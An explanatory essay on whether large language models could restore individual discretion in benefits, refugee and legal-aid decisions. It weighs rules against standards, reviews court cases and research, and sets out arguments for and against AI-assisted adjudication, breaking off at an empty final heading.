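# Language models and individual discretion in benefits, immigration and legal-aid decisions

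## What individual discretion is and how forms, scores and rules narrowed it

Administrative adjudication is the process by which a public agency, rather than a court, decides individual claims, such as those for unemployment pay, disability benefits, asylum or a licence. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* that US agencies decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined. The official who decides a claim, called the adjudicator, often has some individualised discretion, which is the power to fit the decision to a person's circumstances within legal limits.

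Since the 1960s, agencies have replaced much of that power with forms, scores and fixed rules. Large language models (LLMs), systems trained on large amounts of text to read and write language, have reopened the question of individual judgment because they can work from a narrative account, meaning what claimants say or write about their situation in their own words. Whether LLMs could bring that judgment back depends in part on what agencies gave up and why.

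### Rules, standards and street-level bureaucrats

Legislators can write a condition as a rule or as a standard. A rule fixes in advance which facts lead to which result, such as that a claim filed after 365 days fails. A standard, such as "good cause" for leaving a job, requires an official to weigh the facts of each case. Rules are easy to apply and predictable, but they give bad results in cases their drafters did not foresee. Standards let officials deal with those cases, but two officials may apply the same standard differently, and a refused claimant cannot easily tell whether the facts or the official led to the refusal. Most schemes use both. In US unemployment insurance, a claimant must have earned enough over a set period, which officials can calculate, and must have lost the job through no fault of their own, which often requires judgment.

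In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky called the officials who do this weighing "street-level bureaucrats". *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes them as public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in granting benefits or imposing sanctions. Lipsky's larger claim was that the routines they invent to cope with uncertainty and work pressure determine what the public actually gets, so policy is made in "the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers".

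Officials' workload shapes their decisions as much as their freedom to decide does. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes street-level work as a product of both scarcity and discretion. A full assessment of every welfare applicant would take more time than any office has, so officials choose whom to look at closely, and some of what people now miss as individual judgment was this rationing of time.

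Individual discretion had both good and bad effects in the old Dutch system of student grants. Officials knew many of their students, rang them to ask how they were doing, and estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept no proper accounts. They also gave some girls less than boys, reasoning that girls could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

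### Why agencies moved to forms and scores

Stories like these added to an old fear of arbitrary officials. The economist Friedrich Hayek warned of an administrative apparatus "before which the individual is helpless". Bovens and Zouridis describe how European states protected people against it over the twentieth century with general laws that officials must follow, supervisors who countersign, and courts that hear appeals. These safeguards limited discretion but still left it to a person.

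Heavy caseloads narrowed discretion further. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) records about 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal year 1981, more than a quarter of a million of which needed a hearing before a judge. At that volume, unequal treatment is hard to see and harder to correct. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) traces wide differences between US disability judges from the 1970s to the present, which appeared to come from subjective factors. As one remedy, the paper reports, the agency stopped having analysts for its appeals body write up each case in free form and gave them an electronic questionnaire built on a decision tree that covers some 2,000 possible types of decision.

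Forms and rules have not eliminated wrong or inconsistent decisions. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of food stamp refusals are incorrect, and they use the phrase "benefits roulette" for systems where the outcome may depend more on the adjudicator than on the facts. Because the agencies involved already rely heavily on forms and rules, these failures are as much evidence of overload as of too much discretion. They also mean that a replacement would not have to be very accurate or consistent to be an improvement.

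### From street level to system level

Bovens and Zouridis divide the change into three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, the official meets the applicant and decides. In a screen-level bureaucracy, an official still handles the case, but through a computer, where client data go into fixed templates and decision trees determine much of the result. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software decides the ordinary case and staff see only the exceptions. Each step made the next more likely, because automating one part of a process requires standard inputs from the part before it.

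By 2014, computers decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns the Dutch authorities received each year and 77% of Dutch applications for child benefit. Most parents only had to check an application that the system had already filled in. It is hard to object to automating decisions on a benefit that depends on little more than the birth of a child.

Zouridis and colleagues argue that discretion moved to the people who translate legislation into software and never see an individual case. But a 2007 study of Dutch agencies found that staff kept room for interpretation and that computers concealed it. Officials who enter the data can also still slant it. Zouridis and colleagues make their argument about large payment and tax agencies and do not extend it to social work or the courts.

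The failure that critics usually cite happened in Michigan, where the state's labour department began using an automated system in 2013 to detect fraudulent unemployment claims. Magesh and colleagues recount that the system falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000. A mistake in such a system affects every claimant whose file triggers it, whereas a prejudiced caseworker harms the people on one caseload.

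### A grid, a score and a deadline

US disability benefits go to people who cannot do their former work or any other substantial work in the national economy, given their age, education and experience. Until 1978, vocational experts testified about which jobs a claimant could still do, and critics complained that the experts treated similar people differently. The government then published a matrix, now known as the grid, based on four factors: physical ability, age, education and work experience. Each factor is divided into a few categories, and the grid lists whether suitable jobs exist for each combination.

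Carmen Campbell, a 52-year-old hotel maid with a back condition, had no lawyer at her hearing. The judge found that she could still do "light work" and refused her claim, as the grid directed. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the use of the grid. It held that the agency must decide what an individual claimant can do from evidence at a hearing, but may settle by a general rule which jobs exist in the country, because that is the same for everyone. The regulations also required judges to apply the grid only to claimants it described accurately.

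Justice Brennan agreed with the result but noted that the judge had not followed up when Campbell said at the hearing that she could not lift things. The agency later found her disabled on a new application because of severe emotional complications that the first hearing never explored. The grid had no category for these complications, and the exception that would have covered them could help only if someone asked about them.

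Scoring systems narrow discretion in a second way, by reducing a person's circumstances to a number. Homelessness services in over a thousand North American communities have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT for triage, the sorting of people by urgency before a full decision or service. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) explain that a person answers a set list of questions, 35 in the version for single adults, and a fixed rubric converts the answers into one acuity score. A higher score means a higher place in the queue. Much of the questionnaire's appeal is that staff need little training to use it.

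The tool's questions can group very different situations together. One covers homelessness caused by a relationship breakdown, an abusive relationship, or relatives or friends whose actions led to an eviction. A woman who fled a violent partner and a man evicted because of his brother's parties can both truthfully answer yes. Critics say that the tool is biased against some groups and oversimplifies complex needs. In many places caseworkers still make the final decision, and earlier research that Pokharel and colleagues cite suggests that this has some value. Before assignments became formulaic, caseworkers sometimes favoured less vulnerable households, which then gained more from intensive help. But this departed from the principle of "most vulnerable first", which communities have since deliberately adopted.

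Canada recently turned a standard into a rule. Under Bill C-12, which became law in March 2026, people who entered the country after 24 June 2020 and claim refugee protection more than a year after their first entry can no longer go before the tribunal that holds oral hearings. An immigration officer assesses the risk to them instead, usually on paper, and they cannot appeal on the merits. Adjudicators used to weigh the delay and the claimant's explanation for it case by case. Under the new provision no explanation counts, even trauma or a war that broke out at home after the claimant arrived. In June 2026 the government proposed exceptions only for unaccompanied minors and people who had submitted their documents in time.

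The government's case rests on a backlog of about 300,000 claims, on the clarity of a single date, and on the premise that genuine refugees come forward promptly. Rehaag (2026), in *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar*, tested that premise on 28,852 published decisions from 2006 to 2025. An LLM read and classified the decisions, and Rehaag judged 292 of a random sample of 293 classifications defensible. Where the timing was clear, about one claim in nine was late. Of the late claims, 41.5% involved persecution over gender, sexual orientation or gender identity, against 31.1% of the timely ones. Success rates on review differed too:

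| Claimant succeeded | Gender or sexual-orientation claims, late | Same, timely | Other claims, late | Other claims, timely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee Appeal Division | 28% | 31% | 19% | 25% |
| Federal Court | 38% | 36% | 27% | 35% |

Late claims about gender or sexual orientation did roughly as well as timely ones, although late sexual-orientation claims taken alone did worse at the Appeal Division (27% against 36%). Late claims on other grounds did worse, as the government would expect. A year's delay seems to matter more in some kinds of claim than in others, and a single cut-off date cannot allow for that. However, published decisions are not a random sample, and Rehaag did not control for country of origin, year or legal representation.

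### The right to be heard as an individual

Courts have limited how far an agency may narrow individual discretion. New York City used to stop a family's welfare payments after a review in which the family could submit a written statement but could not appear in person. A full hearing came only later. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a person cut off by mistake may have nothing to live on while waiting for that hearing. It required the city to hear recipients in person before stopping payments, in a manner "tailored to the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard".

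The U.S. Supreme Court's reasons for not relying on paper still hold up. Many recipients could not write effectively. A written statement cannot adjust to the points that trouble the decider, and it is a poor basis for judging whether someone is truthful. The city also could not rely on the caseworker who had gathered the evidence against a recipient to present the recipient's side. The decider had to give reasons and name the evidence relied on, though a full trial was unnecessary. Justice Black, in dissent, objected that more than nine million people received such aid and that the state would now have to keep paying even the fraudulent ones until it had heard them. Thirteen years later, the same concern for an overburdened agency helped persuade the Court to uphold the disability grid.

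English law has a related principle in the rule against fettering discretion. An official with statutory discretion may adopt a policy for using it, but may not apply the policy so rigidly as to refuse to listen to someone who says their case is different. The nearest American equivalent is the U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning on the grid, which relied on the claimant's chance to show that the guidelines did not fit. Canada's Supreme Court held in 1985 that a refugee claim that depends on credibility requires an oral hearing. Government lawyers say Bill C-12 respects this because officers can hold a hearing in such cases.

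### What a language model takes in

A score is calculated from features, which are coded items about a person such as age, income or a yes-or-no answer. Its designers choose the features and decide how much each one counts, so a fact outside the list has no effect, however important it is, and the same answers always give the same total. An LLM is trained to predict how text continues, and it produces an answer from all the text the agency gives it, such as the claimant's account, the employer's reply, the regulations and the instructions. Nobody has to list beforehand which facts may count, so a sick parent or a letter to a manager can affect the output, but so can spelling, tone or a foreign-sounding name. The output is also less consistent than a score. Pokharel and colleagues found that two small models ranking homeless households in St. Louis gave different orders on different runs.

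Unemployment claims show what is at stake in the choice of input. Someone who left a job to look after a sick relative may qualify. A claimant may also mention worries about staffing and safety in passing, and it is then the adjudicator's job to find out whether they meet the legal test. Take an invented claimant, a care worker who has quit a night job in a residential home. On a form, her claim might come down to six fields:

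| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Occupation | Care worker |
| Time in job | 3 years |
| Earnings in qualifying period | Sufficient |
| How the job ended | Quit |
| Main reason (choose one) | Personal or family |
| Was work still available? | Yes |

In her own words it might read like this:

> I did nights at the home for three years. In January they cut us from three carers to one on my floor, for 22 residents. In February a man fell while I was in another room, and I wrote to the manager about it twice. My father lives with me and had a stroke last autumn. My sister used to sit with him at night but she has moved away. I asked for day shifts and the manager said maybe in the summer. By then I was staying late most mornings to finish the work and Dad was on his own until I got back. On 9 March I found him on the kitchen floor. I gave notice that week. I would have stayed if they had given me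 days.

Because the fifth field takes only one answer, the claim omits the staffing cuts and doesn't show how her two reasons were connected. The cuts kept her at work late in the mornings, which left her father alone. The fields also leave out the two letters, the request for day shifts, and her willingness to keep working in the daytime. An adjudicator deciding whether she had good cause would want all of this information, since it bears on how bad conditions were and whether she tried to keep the job. The entry "Work still available: yes" is accurate, but read alone it counts against her.

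Her account is also incomplete. It gives only her side, and the employer may have a rota that shows two carers working on the floor. She does not say when she asked for day shifts or whether the manager ever answered her letters, so a good adjudicator would phone her and ask.

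## The case that language models can bring individual judgment back

No large agency can examine every claim as closely as the care worker's would require. Spending one extra hour on each of the 2.3 million US disability claims of fiscal year 1981 would have required about 1,300 more full-time officials. Some writers on law and government argue that LLMs remove this obstacle, so that agencies could again fit decisions to individual circumstances, and more consistently than officials used to.

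### Rigid and capricious at once

*Adaptive Administration*, a chapter in the technology and democracy book *Plurality*, starts from the seemingly contradictory complaints that bureaucracy is rigid and that it is capricious. As an example of rigidity, a Dutch airline shredded hundreds of live squirrels in the late 1990s because they lacked the right papers to pass through Schiphol airport. Bureaucracy seems capricious when nobody can follow the rules and the officials who apply them have too much power. The chapter traces both problems to the limited information agencies use. Forms leave out most of a person's life, partly on purpose, since ignoring some facts is a way of being fair. Agencies then add complexity to deal with people who do not fit, until the system stops working properly.

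Early AI did not help with this, because programmers in the 1970s and 1980s interviewed experts and turned their answers into nested yes-or-no questions, in effect automating the form. Generative models learn from examples instead, and can take in varied, unstructured accounts. Plurality expresses the hope that they could respond as "a thoughtful and knowledgeable expert might", with some reproducibility and without specialised forms. It also raises the possibility that models could translate between cultural norms as they do between languages, so that an official could make sense of customary family or land arrangements that national law overlooks.

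The chapter's public-service examples are more modest. In one, a farmer in rural India speaks a local language into a basic phone, and a model finds the right form and explains how to complete it. This helps the farmer apply, but an official or a fixed rule still decides the claim. The chapter also admits that generative models are opaque and can inherit bias from their data and makers. It concedes that the models may do little about discretion and human bias, because it is hard to trace which past human behaviour shapes an output. This is a large concession, since capricious treatment was half of the original complaint.

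### Accountable discretion

Stephen Goldsmith, a former deputy mayor of New York who directs Harvard's Data-Smart City Solutions project, makes the case from the official's side. In *Government AI, the Road to More Bureaucratic Discretion and Accountability*, published in Vital City, he recalls a Queens restaurant owner fined by inspectors for leaving mozzarella out of the refrigerator while he made pizzas. Under Goldsmith's proposal, software would retrieve the restaurant's history, so the inspector could see at once that this was a first lapse in a clean kitchen and give a warning instead. The software would also handle the paperwork and record who decided what and why. A supervisor could then look for odd patterns, such as an inspector who issues twice as many warnings as her peers, or fines that correlate more strongly with the owner's race than with the severity of the violation.

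Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, set out the theory behind "accountable discretion". Normally an agency gives up some accountability when it allows more discretion, because auditors find it hard to check decisions that vary with the circumstances. They argue that if AI makes it much easier to gather information before a decision and review the decision afterward, the agency can have more of both. They insist that human judgment remain the final authority, so their scheme would bring back the official's judgment, with the model in support.

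The paper is conceptual, and most of its cases involve tools older and simpler than LLMs. In the Swedish municipality of Mölndal, software took over routine eligibility checks for social assistance, which left caseworkers more time for clients. Danish caseworkers used scores that predicted long-term unemployment and discussed borderline cases with each other, but they also said the scores led them to focus on "easier" clients. In Brazil, environmental police officers reported that dashboards led them to favour measurable things, such as patrol frequency, over their own judgment of a situation. Records that let supervisors review officials' use of discretion can also discourage officials from exercising it.

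In *Fixing the Sixties*, Howard is just as critical of "mindless rules", but he would simplify the law and give officials back the responsibility for deciding, which doesn't require AI.

### Cheap prediction

The economic version of the argument is older than today's LLMs. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. A rule tends to cost more to draft than a standard, because lawmakers settle its content before people act, but less to apply. If a rule costs *D* more to draft and saves *s* on each of *n* cases, it is cheaper overall whenever *n* × *s* is greater than *D*. With a million claims a year, saving $10 on each would cover an extra $10 million of drafting in one year. Mass benefit schemes have a very large *n*, so rules are cheaper even when *s* is small. If a machine could apply a standard for almost nothing, *s* would fall towards zero and rules would lose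 their cost advantage.

In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, the law professors Casey and Niblett (2017) think that advances in prediction will make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, which they call micro-directives, and send each citizen the one that fits the situation. Casey and Niblett say a micro-directive offers the benefits of rules and standards "without the costs of either". In a later essay, *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law*, they compare it to a smart traffic light. A yield sign is a standard and a stop sign is a clumsy rule, whereas the light responds to traffic and shows the driver only red or green. They also cite a study of bail decisions in which machine learning assessed risk more accurately than judges did, enough that courts could have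 detained fewer defendants and still had less crime.

This may not be individual judgment. *An Order, Most Fixed*, a law review essay, describes the micro-directive as an "algorithmic rule regime". That seems right, because the command is specific to one person but comes from a rulebook too large for anyone to read. Casey and Niblett were writing about predictions from data. LLMs extend their argument to facts that nobody has coded, which are the facts a form leaves out.

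### The argument in four steps

Put together, these writings support the following argument:

1. Agencies decide by rules because reading every case closely costs too much.
2. LLMs make reading cheap.
3. Agencies can therefore afford to apply standards to everyone.
4. A single model applies a standard more evenly than thousands of officials do, so individual treatment no longer has to mean unequal treatment.

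If all four steps hold, the care worker and everyone else who left a job that week will each get a decision based on their whole account.

### What rules do besides saving money

Cost explains much of the move to rules, but reformers and unions had other motives. Goldsmith himself traces New York's rules to the Progressive era, when reformers wanted to end the corruption of the Tammany Hall political machine. Unions later added work rules to protect their members from supervisors. Making cases cheaper to read doesn't address the fear of corruption or of supervisors, but keeping a good record of each decision might.

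In *The Death of Law*, a reply to Casey and Niblett and others, Endicott and Yeung (2021) distinguish several things a law can do well. Their example is drink-driving. A ban on driving while "unduly dangerous" fits the law's purpose exactly, but leaves drivers at the mercy of whoever applies it. A fixed blood-alcohol limit fits less well, since alcohol affects people differently, but it gives the police a ground for acting that is hard to abuse or dispute. Other rules, such as speed limits, also tell people in advance what the law requires.

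Computing may ease the problem of advance notice. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that as machines get better at searching and predicting the law, standards become less uncertain and so more attractive. Before she resigned, the care worker could have asked a model what she would have to show, and then put her request for day shifts in writing. The same advice would also help someone make a weak claim look stronger. Casey and Niblett acknowledge a similar difficulty in tax, where people who know exactly how the law applies can arrange their affairs to get around its purpose.

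The objection from equality is harder to answer. Endicott and Yeung imagine a system that assesses each person's competence to vote. They would keep the voting age however accurate the system was, because people should have the vote simply as members of the community. A similar argument applies to child benefit. Replacing its simple rule with a standard of need would require parents to explain their households to the state, and this would be no less intrusive if a language model read their explanations very attentively.

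Rules also let a legislature settle a question permanently. If language models reduced the work of reading refugee claims, that would weaken the argument that Canada needs its one-year limit to control backlogs, but legislators could still want a single clear date. While the limit stands, a model cannot give any weight to a claimant's reasons for delay, even if it interprets them perfectly.

### What stays expensive

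The second step is the strongest, though it is limited. An LLM can read the care worker's account in seconds and pick out what the form missed, but it cannot check the account against the employer's rota. Somebody has to ask for the rota, wait for it and decide whom to believe.

*Getting in the Door* (2024), a study of intake for civil legal aid, tested whether LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could apply complicated eligibility rules to problems as laypeople describe them. In a qualitative review, an expert marked the overall result correct in 73% of cases, but found that in 63% the tool had missed follow-up questions that would have improved the intake. These results show a gap between applying rules and finding out facts. Those models are now two years old, and newer ones probably ask better questions, but a claimant or an employer still has to spend time answering each one.

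Agencies would also have to pay to repair their own records. Goldsmith warns that most city data sits in ageing systems that do not connect, and that without repairs "faster answers will just be faster wrong answers". Agencies may also receive more material, because claimants can use LLMs to write long submissions as easily as agencies can use them to read. Goldsmith and Yang expect that many local governments will struggle to process what citizens send them through AI tools.

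### Reading and judging

Deciding whether the care worker had good cause means weighing what she wrote as well as understanding it. Some evidence suggests that LLMs can do more than match words to a rule. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) asked models to judge whether people in short scenarios had violated a rule. The models' ratings followed the rule's purpose as well as its text, much as human ratings do. Changing the instructions and the rating scale shifted the answers, but the pattern remained, and it also appeared in smaller, cheaper models. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) examines judgments about negligence, consent and the meaning of contracts, and concludes that LLMs are reliable enough to justify careful use in legal practice. Agreement with people on short scenarios is encouraging, but it does not show how a model will treat a sympathetic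 claimant whom a binding rule excludes.

A decider also needs to know what goal the decision should serve. Casey and Niblett concede that technology cannot supply a law's objective. An algorithm told only to minimise car accidents would set the speed limit at zero, so lawmakers must also say how much they value travel time, fuel and clean air. Unemployment insurance has competing aims too. An agency that mainly wants to protect people forced out of work by circumstances will be lenient towards the claimant who quit after the manager said "maybe in the summer", while one that mainly wants to discourage quitting will ask why she did not wait.

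The algorithms Casey and Niblett had in mind would have forced lawmakers to choose openly between such aims. An LLM can return an answer from the words "good cause" even if lawmakers never state how to balance the aims, because its training and the instructions someone wrote for it set the balance. That makes an LLM much easier to adopt, but it means a company and a few officials choose between the aims, largely unseen. Goldsmith and Yang see the same danger when governments treat AI as a technical purchase.

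Casey and Niblett suggest getting round the problem by training a system to predict what past judges would have decided. This could suit questions such as who counts as an employee, where lawmakers cannot agree on an aim but are content with the case law. They acknowledge that the system would repeat any bias that past judges shared, have little to go on in unusual cases, and stop the law from developing once judges no longer produce new decisions. Benefits agencies have a more basic difficulty, because where many past refusals were wrong, as the food stamp estimate suggests, those refusals are poor training data.

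Endicott and Yeung would object even if the predictions were perfect. They call such outputs "simulations of judgment", because no one who can answer for the result has weighed the arguments. They had in mind systems that find patterns in past cases. An LLM can at least write reasons that address a claimant's points, but those reasons may not be what produced the decision, and the model cannot be answerable for it as an official is.

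### One model in place of many officials

If one model with one set of instructions handles every claim, a claimant's outcome no longer depends on which official picks up the file. Casey and Niblett list a reduction in outlying decisions among the main gains from automation. LLMs do not guarantee this gain, as the shifting rankings of homeless households in St. Louis showed.

Even a consistent model can treat like cases differently if people describe them differently. Suppose a second carer left the same home for the same reasons and wrote only, "Had to quit to look after my dad." A good adjudicator would phone both women and learn that their situations matched. A model that decided from the text alone would favour the first every time. It would also repeat its other mistakes across the whole caseload, as Michigan's fraud system did. Goldsmith's version avoids some of this by leaving decisions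 with many officials and using software to find those whose decisions differ from their colleagues', but the results would be less uniform.

### What would have to be true

The argument is most promising for claims like the care worker's, where the law already requires judgment and officials mainly lack time. For it to succeed there, the agency would have to use some of the reading time it saves to find missing facts, especially for people who write little. Lawmakers, or officials who answer to them, would have to explain the purpose of "good cause" clearly enough for a reviewer to recognise a wrong answer. The model's decisions on the same facts would have to vary less than those of the adjudicators it replaced or advised, and be at least as accurate. The agency would also need to find and correct wrong refusals quickly.

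## The case that discretion needs an accountable human

Even if a model met all of those conditions, so that its decisions on claims like the care worker's were accurate, consistent and easy to correct, some lawyers and philosophers would still want a person to decide. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, separates critics' worries about any new government technology, such as error and bias, from worries specific to AI, including its inability to take part in "democratic reason-giving". Better testing can reduce error and bias, but the case for a human decider rests more on five objections about who decides and why, and answering one of them does not answer the others.

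### Reasons written after the fact

Of 1,041,383 people who applied for US disability insurance in one year, 36% were approved at first and 59% eventually. So more than 200,000 people waited, some for years, for benefits they were owed. To shorten such waits, the Social Security Administration already uses software that searches applications for the names of certain serious illnesses and speeds up those claims. *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration* (Pasquale and Malgieri, 2024) describes a more ambitious, hypothetical program that would score a claim by how closely its words resemble those of past successful claims.

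In their example, a claimant needs 100 points and loses 50 if she can walk. If her medical record shows that she walks with a frame, and only for 300 feet, the deduction might fall to 25. Machine learning would then adjust the deduction to fit past decisions better, to 20 for some combinations of circumstances and 30 for others, with exceptions to the exceptions, until nobody could explain why a particular claim fell short.

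An agency might then ask an LLM to write the explanation. The text could cite the right precedents and facts from the file, but it would be written after the score was produced. Pasquale and Malgieri consider this even worse than the common human fault of choosing a result and then looking for reasons. A claimant who rebutted the stated reason would be disputing a text that had played no part in the decision.

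They also worry about judges who decide for themselves and let a model write up the result. Writing an opinion makes a judge return to the statute, and sometimes the judge's mind changes in the process. A tool that quickly produces good support for a first impression takes away that chance to reconsider. The same concern applies to what Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Judicial Simulation*, call "simulated judgments", where LLMs contribute to the opinion and the judge keeps control and responsibility, because a judge could formally keep both while thinking less about the case.

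The law professor Eugene Volokh, however, has proposed a test that would let courts use a program's opinions if nobody can tell them from those of expert human judges. Litigants have always had to go by the written opinion, since they cannot inspect a judge's private reasoning. Pasquale and Malgieri answer that the law keeps changing, so people would have to keep repeating the test, which would use up some of the savings. They also argue that a system built to predict the next word cannot apply law to facts. This second argument is weaker, since how a model was trained does not settle what it can do.

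A more practical reply is that claimants use reasons to challenge decisions. Suppose the agency refuses the care worker because she never asked for different hours, and she then produces her written request. If the stated reason was the real one, that evidence should at least reopen the decision. With a model, the agency can check this by running the claim again with only that fact corrected, which it can't do with an official. The check has limits, because several facts may jointly support a refusal, and correcting one of them might rightly change nothing. But over many claims it would show whether the reasons in the letters had much to do with the results.

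As a compromise, Pasquale and Malgieri would let software grant some urgent claims without written reasons, as an emergency measure outside ordinary legal procedure, but never refuse a claim that is even slightly plausible. This suits disability insurance, where one person's award does not noticeably reduce what others receive, but it would not work for transitional housing in St. Louis, where giving a place to one household means refusing it to another.

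### Someone to answer for the result

Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, treats the replacement of civil servants by AI as a constitutional question. On this view, discretion is compatible with democracy when an official gives reasons for using it and answers for them. Software that works from statistical regularities can obscure who is responsible, and it tends to mishandle atypical cases, which most need individual attention. Anastasopoulos wants governments to separate the decisions they may standardise from those that must stay under human control because they involve fairness or rights. For these he proposes a "centaur" model, in which AI supports officials without replacing them.

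Calo and Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that legislatures gave agencies enormous power because agencies were supposed to respond expertly and nimbly to changing conditions. In their view, an agency that hands its work to software and then cannot explain or fix the results has a weaker claim to that power.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, agree that a human must be responsible, and their explanation is unusually concrete. Accountability works only on someone who responds to penalties. Officials care about their jobs, their promotions and their liberty, and software has none of these to lose. But they deny that AI must make responsibility disappear. They call an arrangement in which it does disappear an "ethics sink", and they blame such sinks on the way people design the technology and the institution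 around it. They would allow AI under three conditions:

- Clear and just lines of human accountability remain in place.
- The people whose work it supports can verify that it is functioning correctly.
- It harms neither the agency's legitimacy nor its stewardship, meaning its role in keeping public institutions stable over the long term.

Accountability in a bureaucracy never rested on the frontline official alone. Schmitz and Bryson describe an old bargain in which civil servants give up some freedom to act on their convictions and bear little blame for decisions that follow the rules. Responsibility runs up the hierarchy to elected politicians. A named official who chose a model, tested it and can switch it off may be easier to hold to account than hundreds of caseworkers who each interpreted "good cause" in their own way.

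A model's discretionary judgments are hard to verify. A caseworker can easily check whether software added up someone's earnings correctly. But to check whether a model gave proper weight to the staffing cuts and the father's stroke, she would have to read the account and weigh it herself, which is the work the agency was hoping to save. Checking only a sample would take less time, but then nobody would have considered most claimants' cases.

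### A judge who could be in the claimant's place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that some decisions should be reserved for people even if machines become better at making them. They think that in a democracy, those who judge should be vulnerable to the same kind of judgment. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that she could one day be the defendant, so the verdict is a form of self-rule. An AI judge runs no such risk, and they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants.

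In a later essay, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible and that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle. Their argument rests on duty, so no accuracy figure could refute it.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves. Democratic government may need it from human judges but not from machines, provided the machines achieve those ends in another way. One such end might be care. A judge who could later be a defendant has a motive to be careful, but a machine may not need a motive. People who value the shared vulnerability for its own sake will not accept this argument, and more evidence about AI is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

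The argument is also somewhat weaker outside the jury room. An unemployment adjudicator could lose her job and file a claim, but a Canadian citizen who assesses refugee claims will never need refuge in Canada. Adjudicators can also show mercy only where the law allows it. An unemployment adjudicator cannot waive the earnings requirement out of pity, but she may be able to waive repayment when an agency has overpaid someone by mistake and the person has spent the money on rent. The case for a human is much stronger for hardship decisions of that kind.

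### From equitable to codified justice

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) contrast equitable justice, which relies on discretionary moral judgment in the individual case, with codified justice, which applies standard procedures to a set of facts. Real systems mix the two. AI makes codified justice cheap to administer and gives it an appearance of impartiality. Re and Solow-Niederman expect that as AI spreads, officials and the public will value standardisation more and discretion less, which will make further automation attractive.

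The law itself could change to suit the software. Suppose, for example, that a murder law requires a "malignant heart". If AI could handle every other element of the crime, having a human judge the moral element would start to look inefficient, and lawmakers might redefine murder in measurable terms. An unemployment agency could likewise replace "good cause" with a list of accepted reasons and a required document for each.

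According to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, Re and Solow-Niederman do not regard codified justice as new, since sentencing guidelines and the disability grid came before it. Canada's one-year limit on refugee claims also shows that a backlog can be reason enough to abolish a standard. Re and Solow-Niederman's forecast predates LLMs that can read a narrative account, and such models might have the opposite effect by making standards cheaper to apply. But agencies will want to test a model before relying on it, and it is much easier to write an answer key for a rule than for a standard. Managers who can prove that their model applies the 365-day deadline correctly, but cannot prove the same for "good cause", will have a reason to ask for more deadlines.

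In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, Vredenburgh (2023) argues that AI systems often behave like indifferent street-level bureaucrats, which can make an agency's moral outlook too uniform. Schmitz and Bryson take this risk seriously. They draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that officials with different moral dispositions correct and complement each other, and that this variety helps some of them to question instructions or blow the whistle. Uniformity means that a claimant's outcome doesn't depend on which official decides the case, but it does harm when the instruction everyone follows is cruel or unlawful.

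Re and Solow-Niederman consider several remedies, including cautious experiments, building equity into the software and dividing the work between humans and machines. They think the most promising is a larger government role in shaping the market for such systems. The Jotwell review illustrates the division of labour with video refereeing in football. Video generally settles whether a goal was scored, but the referee decides whether a violent tackle deserves a penalty, using the video only as advice. A benefits agency could likewise use software to determine earnings and dates and leave "good cause" to an adjudicator.

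### Judgment moves to whoever writes the instructions

In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2025) doubt that any system can take value judgments out of hard cases. They propose a "law of conservation of judgment", under which a judgment removed from one stage of a decision reappears at another.

To illustrate this, they asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to write opinions as a U.S. Supreme Court justice. One question was whether all bans on elective abortion before a fetus is viable were unconstitutional, as of June 2022. The two models agreed with each other every time, but their answer depended on the instructions:

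| Instruction to the model | Are all such bans unconstitutional? |
|---|---|
| No method given | Yes |
| Decide as a liberal who reads the Constitution as evolving | Yes |
| Follow the Constitution's original public meaning | No |
| The same, with a long note that this meaning is often unclear and judges may then use precedent and moral reasoning | Yes |

Coan and Surden then gave the models standard counterarguments on this question and on one about race in university admissions. Both models reversed their answers in all eight cases. The exercise was small, and Coan and Surden warn against generalising from it. The models are also more than two years old, and newer ones may change their answers less readily. Instructions will probably still affect the answers of newer models, though, because a model that follows instructions will answer differently when they differ.

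One line in a benefits agency's prompt, such as "where records are missing, believe the claimant", could decide thousands of claims. In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy describe AI as speeding up the shift of discretion from street-level to system-level bureaucracies.

This does not necessarily count against models. An agency can publish a prompt for legislators to debate, whereas it cannot publish the private attitudes of a thousand adjudicators. But the company's training also shapes the answer, and that is much harder to publish in a form anyone can debate. The person who wrote the prompt's line about missing records also never meets the claimants, and so will not hear one explain why their case is different.

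### What caseworkers in St. Louis knew

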